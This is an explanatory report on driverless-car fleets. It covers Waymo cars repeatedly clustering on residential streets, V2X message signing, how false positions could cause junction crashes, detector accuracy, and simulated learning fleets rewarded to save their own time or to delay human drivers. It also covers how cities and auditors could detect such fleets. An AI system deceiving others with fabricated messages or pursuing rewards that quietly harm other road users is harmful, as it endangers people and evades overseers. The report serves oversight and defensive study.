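Waymo's cars had already puzzled residents of 15th Avenue, in San Francisco's Richmond District, who reported in October 2021 that the cars kept driving to the dead end of their street, turning round and leaving. One resident, Jennifer King, said there were up to 50 cars on some days, "literally every five minutes", according to NPR's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021). Another told reporters that it had been going on for six or eight weeks, according to Silicon UK.

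Waymo said its cars were obeying signs for Slow Streets, a city programme that discourages through traffic on some residential roads. The signs were on Lake Street, so a car going north on 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn. The company denied that its technology was confused or had a mapping problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's account explains why each car turned round, but not why so many kept entering 15th Avenue.

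Each car had an employee at the wheel who could watch the whole manoeuvre and take over. When neighbours asked about it, the drivers answered that the car was programmed and that they were just doing their job. Each driver saw a single legal U-turn. Residents saw the repetition because they stayed on the street while the cars came and went. Having a person in every car would therefore not have been enough to detect the pattern, unless the drivers compared their trips or someone counted them.

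A similar pattern appeared in Atlanta in May 2026, this time with empty cars. Residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street, had been seeing Waymo cars for about two months, but large groups only for the last couple of weeks. WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers* reports one neighbour's estimate that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 in the morning, or one every 72 seconds. That count may include the same cars returning, and the station's reporter saw only one car, with someone in the driver's seat. But the neighbours' videos support their basic account. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes more than a dozen cars going down the road, turning and leaving the same way.

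One resident put a children-at-play sign in the road. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them got stuck trying to turn around. Residents had contacted Waymo and received no response, so they went to their council member and the state transportation department.

Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait near busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its "fleet partner" to address the routing. It did not explain what had gone wrong. Central dispatch seems a more likely cause than cars reacting to each other, because dozens of empty cars were heading for the same place. But without Waymo's dispatch records, someone watching from the street might not be able to tell a dispatch problem from a map error or a learned route choice.

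A month later, residents of Westchester in Los Angeles complained that Waymo cars were repeatedly parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). The complaint was again about the number of cars and how often they came, since one parked car is not unusual. For street cases, it would be useful to count the empty cars that enter each residential block per day and leave without picking anyone up. A sudden rise on one block would have stood out in San Francisco and Atlanta, probably weeks before the news coverage.

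In all these episodes, neighbours were the first to report a problem publicly. The episodes became known through those reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often neighbours notice such problems or how many similar patterns go unreported. The Second Street case had loud horns, hundreds of potential witnesses and a resident with two cameras. If the same cars had reversed and honked all night on an industrial estate, the press might not have covered it. Public lists of incidents don't remove this bias, since they often depend on the same coverage. The AI Incident Database, for example, documents the honking with press reports.

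The press accounts of these episodes mention no collisions or injuries. This matters because a crash alerts Waymo's staff automatically, whereas a nuisance can continue until complaints get the company's attention. Waymo could partly measure what it had missed by searching its horn records from January 2024 onwards for the same pattern in other lots. The search would show whether its cars had honked at each other before Second Street, in places where no neighbour had a livestream.

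## Vehicles that coordinate by radio and the detection of false messages

The Waymo cars on Second Street honked at each other because they could not recognise one another as Waymos. Radio messages could have solved this by letting each car announce what it was and that it was reversing into a space. But a car that acts on a message also needs a way to check whether the message is true.

### What a safety message contains

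Cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) detect only what is in their line of sight, so they miss a car approaching from behind a building. V2X radio can fill that gap. ITS America (2023), an American transport technology association, describes the two main parts of V2X as radios in vehicles (on-board units) and radios next to the road (roadside units).

The standard American broadcast is the basic safety message. In *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) explain that a vehicle sends it up to ten times a second, and that it includes the time and the vehicle's position, speed and recent path. Each message also carries a digital signature, which the sender's unit computes from the message and a private key, a secret number that stays in secure hardware. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key.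 That key comes in a certificate, a small file signed by a trusted authority. If someone alters even one digit of the position in transit, the check fails.

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough radio receivers could follow it around a city. The certificate system that Brecht and colleagues designed, with support from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), therefore gives each vehicle at least 20 certificates that are valid in the same week. The vehicle switches between them, for example every five minutes. The certificates contain no real-world identity, and separate organisations hold the records that could link them to one car. At 20 a week, each vehicle would need about 1,000 certificates a year, and the 300 million vehicles the system would serve would need roughly 300 billion.

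A valid signature therefore proves that a certified device sent the message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the position in it is right. If a car's positioning system is 3 metres off, its radio will sign the wrong position and every receiver will accept the signature. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, give this gap as their reason for studying misbehaviour detection, the search for false or faulty messages among authentic ones.

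Brecht and colleagues use the same 3 metres in an example where a vehicle reports a position that far to the left of its true one, which sets off alerts in oncoming cars. In 2018 the designers assumed that such an alert would only warn a human driver, so they concluded that an attack on the certificate system would not directly endanger lives. They were more worried that drivers would switch off their radios after too many false warnings. A driverless car has no driver to ignore a false warning. If its ADS brakes or swerves because of a message, the 2018 conclusion no longer holds.

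### Reserving a slot at a junction

Some researchers want vehicles to do much more with radio than warn each other. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, propose replacing traffic lights with a controller that lets cars book a path through a junction:

1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, arrival speed, size and intended turn.
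2. The controller divides the junction into a grid of tiles, simulates the car's path, and works out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If all those tiles are free at the right times, the controller reserves them and sends a confirmation, with limits on how the car may accelerate. Otherwise it sends a rejection.
4. A car with a confirmation crosses on schedule. A car without one must not enter, so it slows down and asks again.

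If two drivers need the same tile at the same time, the controller gives it to the one that asks first, as *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) explains. After rejecting a request, the controller ignores further requests from that car for up to half a second, which stops cars from flooding it.

Suppose the paths of two cars cross on one tile that is 3 metres wide. Each car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), so it occupies the tile for (3 + 4.5) / 15 = 0.5 seconds. Car A requests the tile first and reserves it from 6.0 to 6.5 seconds from now. Car B then requests it from 6.3 to 6.8 seconds. The controller rejects B's request because the two slots overlap by 0.2 seconds. B slows to 12 metres a second and requests the tile from 7.0 to 7.6 seconds. The controller confirms this because B will enter half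 a second after A has left.

In Dresner and Stone's protocol, the request contains an arrival time that the car calculates from its position, so an error in the position makes the arrival time wrong. If A is 9 metres further back than its positioning system reports, it will arrive 0.6 seconds late and occupy the tile from 6.6 to 7.1 seconds. B will enter at 7.0 seconds and hit the back of A. An error of 3 metres would delay A by only 0.2 seconds, and the cars would not collide. In this example, the half-second gap covers errors of up to 7.5 metres.

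B's own sensors would probably detect A in time to brake at least a little. But Dresner and Stone's cars ignore other vehicles inside the junction, because the controller schedules near misses that the cars would otherwise treat as imminent collisions. This makes the junction efficient but removes an independent check on the controller's information.

The protocol handles lost messages much better than false ones. A car that never receives a confirmation waits, so a lost message causes only a delay. A's request, however, arrived intact and could have carried a valid signature, so the controller had no basis for refusing it.

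Dresner and Stone also simulated a car stopping suddenly inside the junction. They counted how many vehicles crashed within a minute, including the first one. The table gives their averages for junctions where all the cars were automated.

| Controller's response | 3 lanes per direction | 6 lanes per direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 |
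| Also broadcasts an emergency message that every car receives | 1.36 | 1.77 |

These results depend on fast detection. The simulation assumed that the crashed car alerted the controller immediately. When Dresner and Stone delayed the response, each second of delay did about as much harm as 20% of cars missing the emergency message, and after five seconds the broadcast had almost no benefit. No person could review a decision that quickly, or check individual reservations at the larger junction, where ten cars arrived every second. People could only set the size of the safety margins beforehand and investigate afterwards.

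### Checking whether a message is plausible

A receiver can test some messages without any other source of information. If its radio has a range of 500 metres and a message gives a position 2 kilometres away, something is wrong. If two messages sent by one car a tenth of a second apart give positions 30 metres apart, the car would have to be moving at 300 metres a second.

These range and speed checks need little computation, but they miss a constant error. If a car adds the same error *c* to each position *p*, the speed between two messages is ((*p*₂ + *c*) − (*p*₁ + *c*)) / *t*. The errors cancel, leaving the car's true speed. Brecht and colleagues' vehicle, which is always 3 metres to the left of where it should be, would therefore pass these checks.

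A car could detect a false message from another vehicle by comparing it with its own camera, radar or lidar data, if the sensors are accurate enough and the other vehicle is in view. But vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio is most useful when the other vehicle is hidden, and then the receiving car has no sensor data to compare the message with. This is probably the most serious weakness of checks by a single car.

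Comparing reports from several vehicles can help detect false messages. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a simulation in which vehicles near a traffic event act as witnesses, each with some chance of being wrong. Receivers keep only the latest report from each sender about an event, and discard reports that are too old, that arrive when the receiver is too far from the event, or that come from senders with revoked certificates. The simulation assumes that every message within radio range arrives, but on a real street, lost messages would leave a receiver with fewer witnesses. It also assumes that the roadside units and the central authority are trustworthy.

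### Vehicles that share what their sensors detect

In shared perception, vehicles exchange sensor data about their surroundings as well as their own positions. A car that can see a pedestrian behind a parked van can send that information to a car that cannot. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, describes a road demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data, triggering a warning about a pedestrian at a junction with an obstructed view.

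When vehicles share sensor data, a false message can add an object that isn't there or remove one that is. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) proposes a defence in which each vehicle also broadcasts an occupancy map, which shows the areas it has found to be free or occupied. The receiver combines these maps and marks an area as unknown if one vehicle reports it as free and another reports it as occupied. It then compares the combined map with the objects in the shared sensor data. An object in a free area may be fabricated, and if an occupied part of the road has no object in the data, a message may have hidden one.

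Suppose one car reports a stalled lorry round a corner, and a second car with a clear view reports an empty lane. A car receiving both reports can detect the conflict but can't determine which report is wrong. Treating the area as unknown is sensible, but a cautious ADS would probably still slow down, so a single false report could hold up traffic even when the check works as intended.

The check cannot work if only one equipped vehicle can see the area, because no other vehicle can confirm or contradict its report. This would happen often while few cars have the equipment. Suppose four other vehicles have a view of the area, and each has a 5% chance of being equipped. The chance that at least one can check the report is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If half of all vehicles were equipped, it would be 94%.

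Agreement between cars is also weak evidence when they all run the same software. The seven Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026 might well have sent each other matching reports of an open lane. Cross-checking can catch a failure with a shared cause only if at least one report comes from a different system, such as another company's car or a roadside camera.

### How well detection works

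Researchers often test detectors on VeReMi, a family of simulated message logs that label each message as genuine or false. The original 2018 version contains five kinds of false position. The latest version, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 kinds of attack in city and motorway traffic, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026). Ulm University's *VeReMi NextGen* reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. A high score on the older data may therefore overstate how good a detector is.

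Real radio data has gaps, and Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested how much these matter. They removed up to 20% of the values from VeReMi logs and trained a detector that examines messages in sequence. Training penalized it more for missing a false message than for flagging a genuine one. With 20% of values missing at random, it had an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.88 on vehicles that kept sending one fixed position, and 0.92 and 0.86 on vehicles that sent random positions. The detector did better than XGBoost, a widely used classification method, when data was missing for ordinary reasons.

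Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and F1 combines the share of false messages the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Together they give only a range for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine messages wrongly flagged. Let *TP* be correct alarms as a share of all decisions. Since F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + errors), the fixed-position F1 of 0.88 with 18% errors means that *TP* is about 66%. That leaves about 16% of decisions as genuine messages that the detector correctly accepted. The false-alarm rate was therefore between zero, if none of the errors were false alarms, and 18 / (18 + 16), or about 53%, if all of them were. For random positions the same calculation gives a range from zero to about 11%. The fixed-position result is therefore much less informative than its F1 score suggests.

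Shared perception seems harder to protect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that existing defences detected fewer than 13% of attacks that its researchers had designed to be inconspicuous. Their own defence, which concentrates on objects that matter for safety, detected 58–84% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same team designed both the attacks and the better defence, so an independent test would be useful. Training data is also scarce. In June, Yüce (2026) published *Synthetic Collective Perception Message Dataset Derived from BurST-ADMA*, a set of simulated training messages for use with a 2025 paper whose title calls the dataset the first of its kind.

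False messages are far more common in test data than they should be on a road, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be wrong in real use. In the 2020 VeReMi data that *FedSecureFormer* (2025) uses, about 42% of message sequences are attacks, if the largest class is genuine traffic. If a detector caught 84% of false messages and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, 92% of its alarms would be correct at that proportion, but fewer than 2% would be if one message in 1,000 were false. At the same 5% rate, a car near 50 others, each sending ten messages a second, would produce about 25 false alarms every second, too many for a remote employee to review.

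Detection scores also leave out how the car responds to a false message. A false position that makes an ADS brake hard on a freeway matters more than one it would have ignored, but both count equally in a score. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* similarly criticizes F2MD, an earlier test framework, for measuring detection and reporting but not how vehicles move.

### How long it takes to revoke a certificate

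When a car detects a suspicious message, it can ignore the message and report it to an authority. In Brecht and colleagues' design, the report contains the suspicious messages and the certificates that came with them. Software at the authority looks for patterns across many reports. If the authority suspects a vehicle, it must find out whether reports about different certificates concern that same vehicle. The privacy rules prevent the authority from working this out alone, so it asks two other organisations, which can reply without disclosing who owns the vehicle.

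The authority then adds the vehicle to a certificate revocation list, and receivers that have the list reject the vehicle's messages. The vehicle needs only one entry, which contains two secret numbers. From these, a receiver can calculate the identifying values in the vehicle's certificates for the current week and every later week. It cannot calculate the values for earlier weeks, so the list does not expose journeys made then.

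People mostly affect this process through its rules. A management body sets guidelines for reviewing revocation requests, and Brecht and colleagues recommend regular audits of the requests between organisations. They leave open whether a person must approve each revocation, which matters because their design has no way to undo one. A wrongly revoked vehicle would need its radio set up again from scratch in a secure environment.

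In the system simulated in *IPEK* (2026), the authority revokes a vehicle only after its trust score has stayed below a threshold for several rounds in a row. This delay prevents one burst of bad reports from removing an honest vehicle, but it also lets a vehicle that is sending false messages continue for longer.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long it takes from the first false message until the last car receives the revocation. Brecht and colleagues suggest that the authority might issue the revocation list daily, and they cite a simulation in which a list sent from one roadside unit and relayed by passing cars covered Zurich within a few hours. Revocation could then take more than a day after the authority's decision, in addition to the time spent investigating. Meanwhile, a car sending ten messages a second broadcasts 36,000 in an hour of driving.

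Blocking a vehicle could take longer to have an effect in Europe. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains that the European system does not actively revoke a vehicle's certificates but refuses to issue new ones when a blocked vehicle asks, so the vehicle can keep using those it has until they expire. On either continent, blocking a vehicle therefore protects other cars from its later messages, and only the receiver's own checks can stop a false message from causing an immediate collision.

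A common-cause failure would especially strain the American design. Brecht and colleagues assume that every vehicle can store at least 10,000 list entries, or about 400 kilobytes. If a software fault gave every Waymo car the wrong position, revoking the 4,488 vehicles in the company's November 2026 recall would fill nearly half that space. Waymo could probably fix the fault sooner with an update, but the revocations would remain. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) proposes revocation that lasts only until a problem is solved, which seems better suited to such a fault.

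### What American cities use in 2026

American cities have some V2X equipment, but they use it mainly to send information to drivers. In September 2026, USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* described demonstrations in Texas and Utah that included vehicles with factory-installed radios. In Texas, the system sent drivers the state of the traffic signals in heavy rain, warned of possible red-light violations and detected vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. The Utah demonstration also included signal priority for public transport, in which a bus can request a green light. Signal priority is the closest of these uses to Dresner and Stone's reservations, but a traffic light still controls who may cross.

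Georgia has gone beyond demonstrations. An undated report in METRO Magazine counts over 1,200 junctions there with connected-vehicle equipment and more than 700 other sites ready for a newer type of radio. In September 2025, Atlanta got the country's first "Day One Deployment District", according to 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone* (2025). But Verizon's *V2X the opportunity is now* cites an estimate of 330,000 junctions with traffic lights in the United States, so Georgia's 1,200 are about 0.4% of the total.

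Equipped vehicles may be scarcer than roadside units. Blackman (2024) reports that a federally funded plan for Maricopa County, Arizona, would connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, to only about 400 vehicles. Those cars could receive plenty of messages from junctions but would rarely meet each other, and cross-checking depends on such meetings. 5GAA, an industry association with an interest in an early date, expects that between 2026 and 2029 carmakers will begin mass deployment of the radio technology used in its shared-perception demonstration.

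Dresner and Stone tested junction reservations only in simulation. They found that a version that accommodates human drivers offers little advantage over ordinary traffic lights while many people still drive. A city would therefore have to install the system well before it got most of the benefit.

Misbehaviour detection has been tested on a real car. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes a demonstration by the French research institute IRT SystemX with Renault Ampere, Eviden and Trialog, in which software checked whether V2X data was plausible and consistent and sent alerts in real time. The demonstration tested the technology and did not provide a service that protects cars on city streets.

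## Simulated fleets that learn which routes to take

Checks on radio messages can detect a car that reports a false position, but not a fleet whose messages are all true and whose choice of roads slows other people down. The evidence on such fleets comes from simulations, many of them by Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. These simulated cars learn their routes by trial and error, whereas the Waymo cars on Second Street followed a honking rule that engineers had written.

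### How a car learns a route

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually chooses the actions that earn higher rewards more often. Engineers choose the reward, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. For a car choosing a route, the reward could be the negative of the travel time, so that a 12-minute trip (−12) earns a higher reward than a 15-minute trip (−15).

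In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many of these programs learn at once in a shared environment. This is harder because what one car learns can stop being true when the others learn it too. A side street that was fast on Monday may be jammed on Tuesday because 50 cars learned to use it. Some methods ignore this problem and let each car treat the others as part of the environment. Others train the cars together with information about the whole fleet, then let each car choose its route alone.

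Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe free software that the Kraków group built for these experiments. A typical experiment has four stages:

1. Simulated people make the same trip every day in SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves each vehicle individually. After each trip, a person updates the time they expect on that route. Someone who expected 20 minutes, took 15, and gives the latest trip a weight of 20% will now expect 19.
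2. Once people's choices have stabilised, the researchers replace some of the drivers with automated cars that make the same trips.
3. The remaining people stop learning, and the automated cars train for thousands of simulated days.
4. Training ends, and the researchers measure everyone's travel times over another 100 days.

The automated cars accelerate and keep their distance as the human drivers do, so any change in travel times comes from the choice of routes. The researchers label a fleet "selfish", "altruistic" or "malicious" according to what its reward measures. The labels don't imply that the cars have any other motive.

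### A thousand cars and two routes

An invented example shows how much the reward matters. Every morning 1,000 cars choose between route A, which takes 5 + *n*/50 minutes, and route B, which takes 15 + *n*/200 minutes, where *n* is the number of cars on that route. Route A is short but congests quickly. Traffic balances with 600 cars on A and 400 on B, because both routes then take 17 minutes and no car would save time by switching.

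Now let a fleet of 400 cars replace 240 of the drivers on A and 160 of those on B. Assume that the other 600 people do not react, so 360 stay on A and 240 on B. If the fleet sends *x* cars along A, that route takes 12.2 + *x*/50 minutes and B takes 18.2 − *x*/200. The fleet's total time is

*x*(12.2 + *x*/50) + (400 − *x*)(18.2 − *x*/200) = 7,280 − 8*x* + *x*²/40,

which is lowest when *x* is 160. The other drivers' total time is 8,760 + 6*x*, so a fleet that wants to delay them as much as possible sends all 400 of its cars along A.

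| What the fleet's objective is | Fleet cars on A | All cars on A | Fleet's average (minutes) | Others' average (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fleet yet | – | 600 | – | 17.0 |
| Minimise its own total time | 160 | 520 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
| Minimise everyone's total time | 40 | 400 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Minimise the others' time | 0 | 360 | 18.2 | 14.6 |
| Maximise the others' delay | 400 | 760 | 20.2 | 18.6 |

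A fleet that looks after itself helps the other drivers even more. When 600 cars are on A, one more car delays each of them by a fiftieth of a minute, or 12 minutes in total. One more car on B, which has 400 cars, delays the others by only 2 minutes in total. A single driver has no reason to consider these delays, but a fleet operator does because part of the delay falls on its own cars. It therefore moves 80 of them from A to B, which shortens the trip for the people still on A.

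This depends on the fleet minimising its cars' total travel time. If each of the 400 cars minimised only its own time, none would gain by switching routes, since both already take 17 minutes. Researchers call both arrangements "selfish", although the two can produce different traffic.

### When the other drivers change routes

Human drivers eventually react by switching routes. If the fleet keeps 160 cars on A, that route at first takes 15.4 minutes and B takes 17.4, so drivers move from B to A until 440 of them are on A. If the fleet keeps all 400 of its cars on A, drivers move to B until only 200 of them are left on A. Either way, the totals return to 600 cars on A and 400 on B, and every trip takes 17 minutes again.

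A fleet that minimises its own time might also recalculate its split each day. With *h* other drivers on A, it does best by sending 340 − *h*/2 cars there. The numbers on A settle at 520 other drivers and 80 fleet cars, which again makes 600. With these two routes, such a fleet can sustain a gain only if it has more than half of all the cars, because there are then too few other drivers to fill A up again. A fleet of 600 would average 16.9 minutes and the others 16.2.

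Real drivers adapt slowly and have habits and preferences, which gives a fleet more room. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers with a similar pair of routes. Each day, a central program calculated the fleet's best split between the routes, using perfect information about what the human drivers were about to do. The fleet itself did not learn. The human drivers kept adjusting for 200 days after the fleet arrived.

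In that simulation, some people stay on the slower route, B, out of personal preference, so A stays faster. A small fleet that minimises its own total travel time puts all its cars on A, which saves the fleet time but slows the people already there. As the fleet grows, it has to spread its cars across both routes to avoid delaying itself. At the default level of congestion, a fleet with more than roughly 25% of the traffic still saves time, but human drivers save more.

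Large fleets that aimed to delay others made traffic swing back and forth between the routes, because the fleet could change how it divided its cars between them overnight while human drivers needed many days to adjust. Everyone's trips took longer. The delay to the operator's own passengers is a good reason to doubt that a company would choose this strategy, but it might have a commercial motive. When Jamróz and colleagues let drivers join or leave the fleet, fleets that delayed others ended up with the largest market share. The researchers describe their model of switching as simplified, however, and say that real switching behaviour is poorly understood.

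### Fleets on real street maps

Experiments with learning fleets use maps of real towns. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with three routes for each trip. After 1,000 days they replaced 377 drivers with automated cars, each of which learned separately. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers' choices stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for 2,000 more. The table gives the change in average travel time between the human-only period and the end, averaged over three runs, with a minus sign for shorter trips.

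| Reward | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish: own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative: own and fleet's time | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive: own time, and delay to humans | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social: own and everyone's time | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: everyone's time | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: delay to humans | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

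The first four rewards produced almost the same traffic, although a car gets one of them for delaying human drivers and another for saving everyone time. Nobody could tell the fleets with these two rewards apart by their travel times. In all four cases, the automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some people had to give up the route they preferred.

The altruistic fleet was rewarded for reducing everyone's travel time, but trips became 7% longer overall, so a fleet's goal can't be reliably inferred from its results. This counts as a departure because the fleet did not do what its designers intended. A malicious fleet that succeeds does what its designers intended and breaks no traffic law, so it would count as a departure only if the operator had promised something else.

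The most recent of these studies, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), simulates 1,035 vehicles on a map of Ingolstadt in Germany and 523 on a map of Provins in France. When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were automated and each minimised its own time, their trips became 3.7% shorter and the human drivers' trips 1.7% longer. Human drivers also lost time in Provins. The human drivers could not change their habits after the fleet arrived, so the figures correspond to the case in the two-route example where nobody reacts.

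The researchers then added a penalty for the delay that each car causes. To measure that delay, they reran each simulated day without the car and compared everyone else's travel times. With a small penalty, the human drivers' loss fell from 1.7% to 1.1%. The researchers also report a gain of 0.05 percentage points for the automated cars, but results varied by about 0.7 points between runs, so this could easily be chance. A larger penalty slowed the automated cars and the traffic as a whole.

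The reruns add about 4.1 million simulations to one training run, so Psarou and colleagues tried applying the penalty to only the most influential cars. When they chose the top 10%, those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before the fleet arrived, while trips for the rest of the fleet became 4.2% shorter. A company that did this would slow some passengers' rides to benefit others, and the passengers would have no way to know.

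### Whether the learning settles

Learning fleets do not always find good routes. In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested four standard learning methods with fleets that replaced 40% of human drivers in simulations of Ingolstadt, Provins and St. Arnoult, a French town with 222 simulated drivers. After 6,000 days of training, two of the methods had not settled and did little better than cars that picked routes at random. Only QMIX beat the human drivers it replaced, in two of three runs in St. Arnoult, and training it for 20,000 days did not help.

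In all three towns, the fleet had shorter trips under a much simpler rule than under any of the learning methods. The rule sends each car along the route that would be fastest on an empty road. Based on these results, an operator would have little reason to switch to learned routing.

The 2026 study used the same Ingolstadt map and number of vehicles, and its automated cars did do better than the human drivers they replaced. But it used a different learning method, trained the cars for 10,000 days, and gave each car an estimate of current travel times. Whether a fleet gains therefore seems to depend heavily on technical choices that nobody outside the company would know about.

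Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied why selfish cars struggle to find the best routes. They built a small network with two routes in which the best outcome for each driver is also the best for everyone. Cars rewarded only for their own speed still failed to reach that outcome, and their travel times averaged 62 to 66 seconds depending on the learning method. When the reward also penalized delay to others, the cars averaged 57 to 59 seconds, and the human drivers' average fell from at least 64 seconds to about 51. The penalty probably helps because it gives the cars more similar goals, so each car's learning disrupts the others less.

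Ten thousand days is about 27 years of daily commuting, so an operator would train the policy in a simulator, as the researchers did, and release it once finished. People on the street would then encounter it all at once, and any difference between the simulator and the city would first appear in real traffic.

### What city traffic data can reveal

None of these fleets would set off an alarm, because every route is legal and nothing prompts a car to request help. Each vehicle's log shows a sensible trip, so any harm appears only in the pattern across many trips, as with the U-turns on 15th Avenue.

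The harm to each person can also be tiny. A typical trip in the Ingolstadt simulation takes about 4.2 minutes, so a 1.7% delay is 4 seconds. No driver would notice that, although it adds up to some 43 minutes a morning across the 621 human drivers. A city might notice, but slowly. If average travel times normally vary by 5% from day to day, traffic engineers would need about 70 days of data from before the fleet's arrival and 70 from after it to distinguish a 1.7% change from chance. Nothing else that affects traffic could change in that time, and even then the engineers would know only that traffic had become slower.

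Cities already count vehicles on many roads, and these counts help if human drivers have not yet adapted to the fleet. In the two-route example, a count of 520 cars on A would be easy to tell from 760, but after drivers adapt, the count is 600 whatever the fleet is optimizing for.

Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, asked whether a city could work out a fleet's routes from total traffic counts. They assume the city knows the fleet's size, its objective, and how traffic affects the travel time on each route. They prove that, under mild conditions, the city can work out the routes if the fleet gives its own time more weight than other people's. This includes malicious fleets, which give other people's time a negative weight.

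The method does not work for a fleet that minimises everyone's time. In the two-route example, such a fleet adds cars to route A until it has 400, so it adds 40 if 360 other drivers are there and 100 if there are 300. The city counts 400 cars either way, so it cannot tell how many belong to the fleet. Jamróz and Kucharski consider this less of a problem, since a city has less need to detect a helpful fleet.

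A more serious difficulty is that the city must already know the fleet's objective. Suppose it counts 600 cars on A. If the fleet minimises its own time and recalculates daily, 80 of those cars are the fleet's. If the fleet maximises delay, all 400 of its cars are there. An investigator would usually be trying to find out which objective the fleet has, and the count can't show this because it is the same in both cases.

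Counting the fleet's own cars on each route would separate those two cases. The operator has this information in its dispatch and trip records. A city could also collect some of it independently, because robotaxis are easy to recognise and a roadside camera could count them. Roadside counts would not work for private cars whose drivers all follow the same navigation service, which Jamróz and Kucharski treat as another kind of fleet.

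Even a count of 400 fleet cars on A would not prove that the operator wanted to delay anyone. The simple rule from the *URB* tests would send them all there too, because A takes 5 minutes on an empty road and B takes 15. To tell the two apart, the city could watch how the fleet responds to a change. Suppose planned roadworks add 11 minutes to route A:

- A fleet following the simple rule moves all 400 cars to B, which is now faster on an empty road.
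- A fleet minimising its own time moves its 80 cars from A to B.
- A fleet maximising delay stays on A at first. One of its cars there costs the 200 other drivers on A a total of 4 minutes, but would cost the 400 on B only 2.

The city controls roadworks, speed limits and signal timings, so it could run this kind of test with changes it was going to make anyway. It would have to record the fleet's response within days, before other drivers adapted. The result would be less clear on real streets, where a fleet might stay on A because its passengers live there.

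The remaining evidence is the objective, which is in the operator's software along with the training records. An auditor could read the reward to see whether it counts delay to other people. That would expose a malicious reward, but the auditor would also need the route records to detect a well-meant one that works badly, as in Csömör. A regulator's access to this evidence depends on what operators must report, as shown by the California rules discussed later.

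### What the simulations leave out

Like commuters, the simulated cars make the same trip at the same time every day and choose a route once, before leaving, whereas robotaxis carry different passengers on every trip, drive empty between rides, and can change route on the way. The *URB* tests also include only one fleet at a time, although several companies may compete in the same city.

The simulated fleets also make up a very large share of the traffic around them. Waymo's vehicles are nowhere near 40% of the traffic in the several American cities where they operate. Results for small fleets are more relevant today, but they come mostly from the two-route model of Jamróz and colleagues, which gives the fleet perfect information that no real operator has. Jamróz and colleagues argue that a fleet would have even more opportunities in real cities, because people there choose less consistently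 and have more routes. That is plausible, but the poor results of learning methods on real maps suggest that those opportunities are hard to find.

None of these studies uses an operator's routing software or trip records, so they cannot show whether any company trains its routing this way. In *RouteRL*, Akman and colleagues presume that operators "like Tesla or Waymo" will use some algorithm to choose routes. They are surely right, but that algorithm can be an ordinary shortest-path search with live traffic data, which involves no learning and no objective concerning other drivers. The team lists detecting malicious routing among its open questions.

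## Two mass stoppages: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

Many driverless cars stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The stoppages were obvious to anyone nearby, whereas a fleet that adds four seconds to everyone's trip could go unnoticed for months. Both stoppages were common-cause failures. Waymo's cars in San Francisco relied on the same group of remote agents, who fell behind during a power cut. The cars in Wuhan belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go and stopped because of what the police called a "system failure". In both cities, cars signalled trouble by sending requests or showing a fault on the passenger's screen, but help came late.

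### The San Francisco blackout

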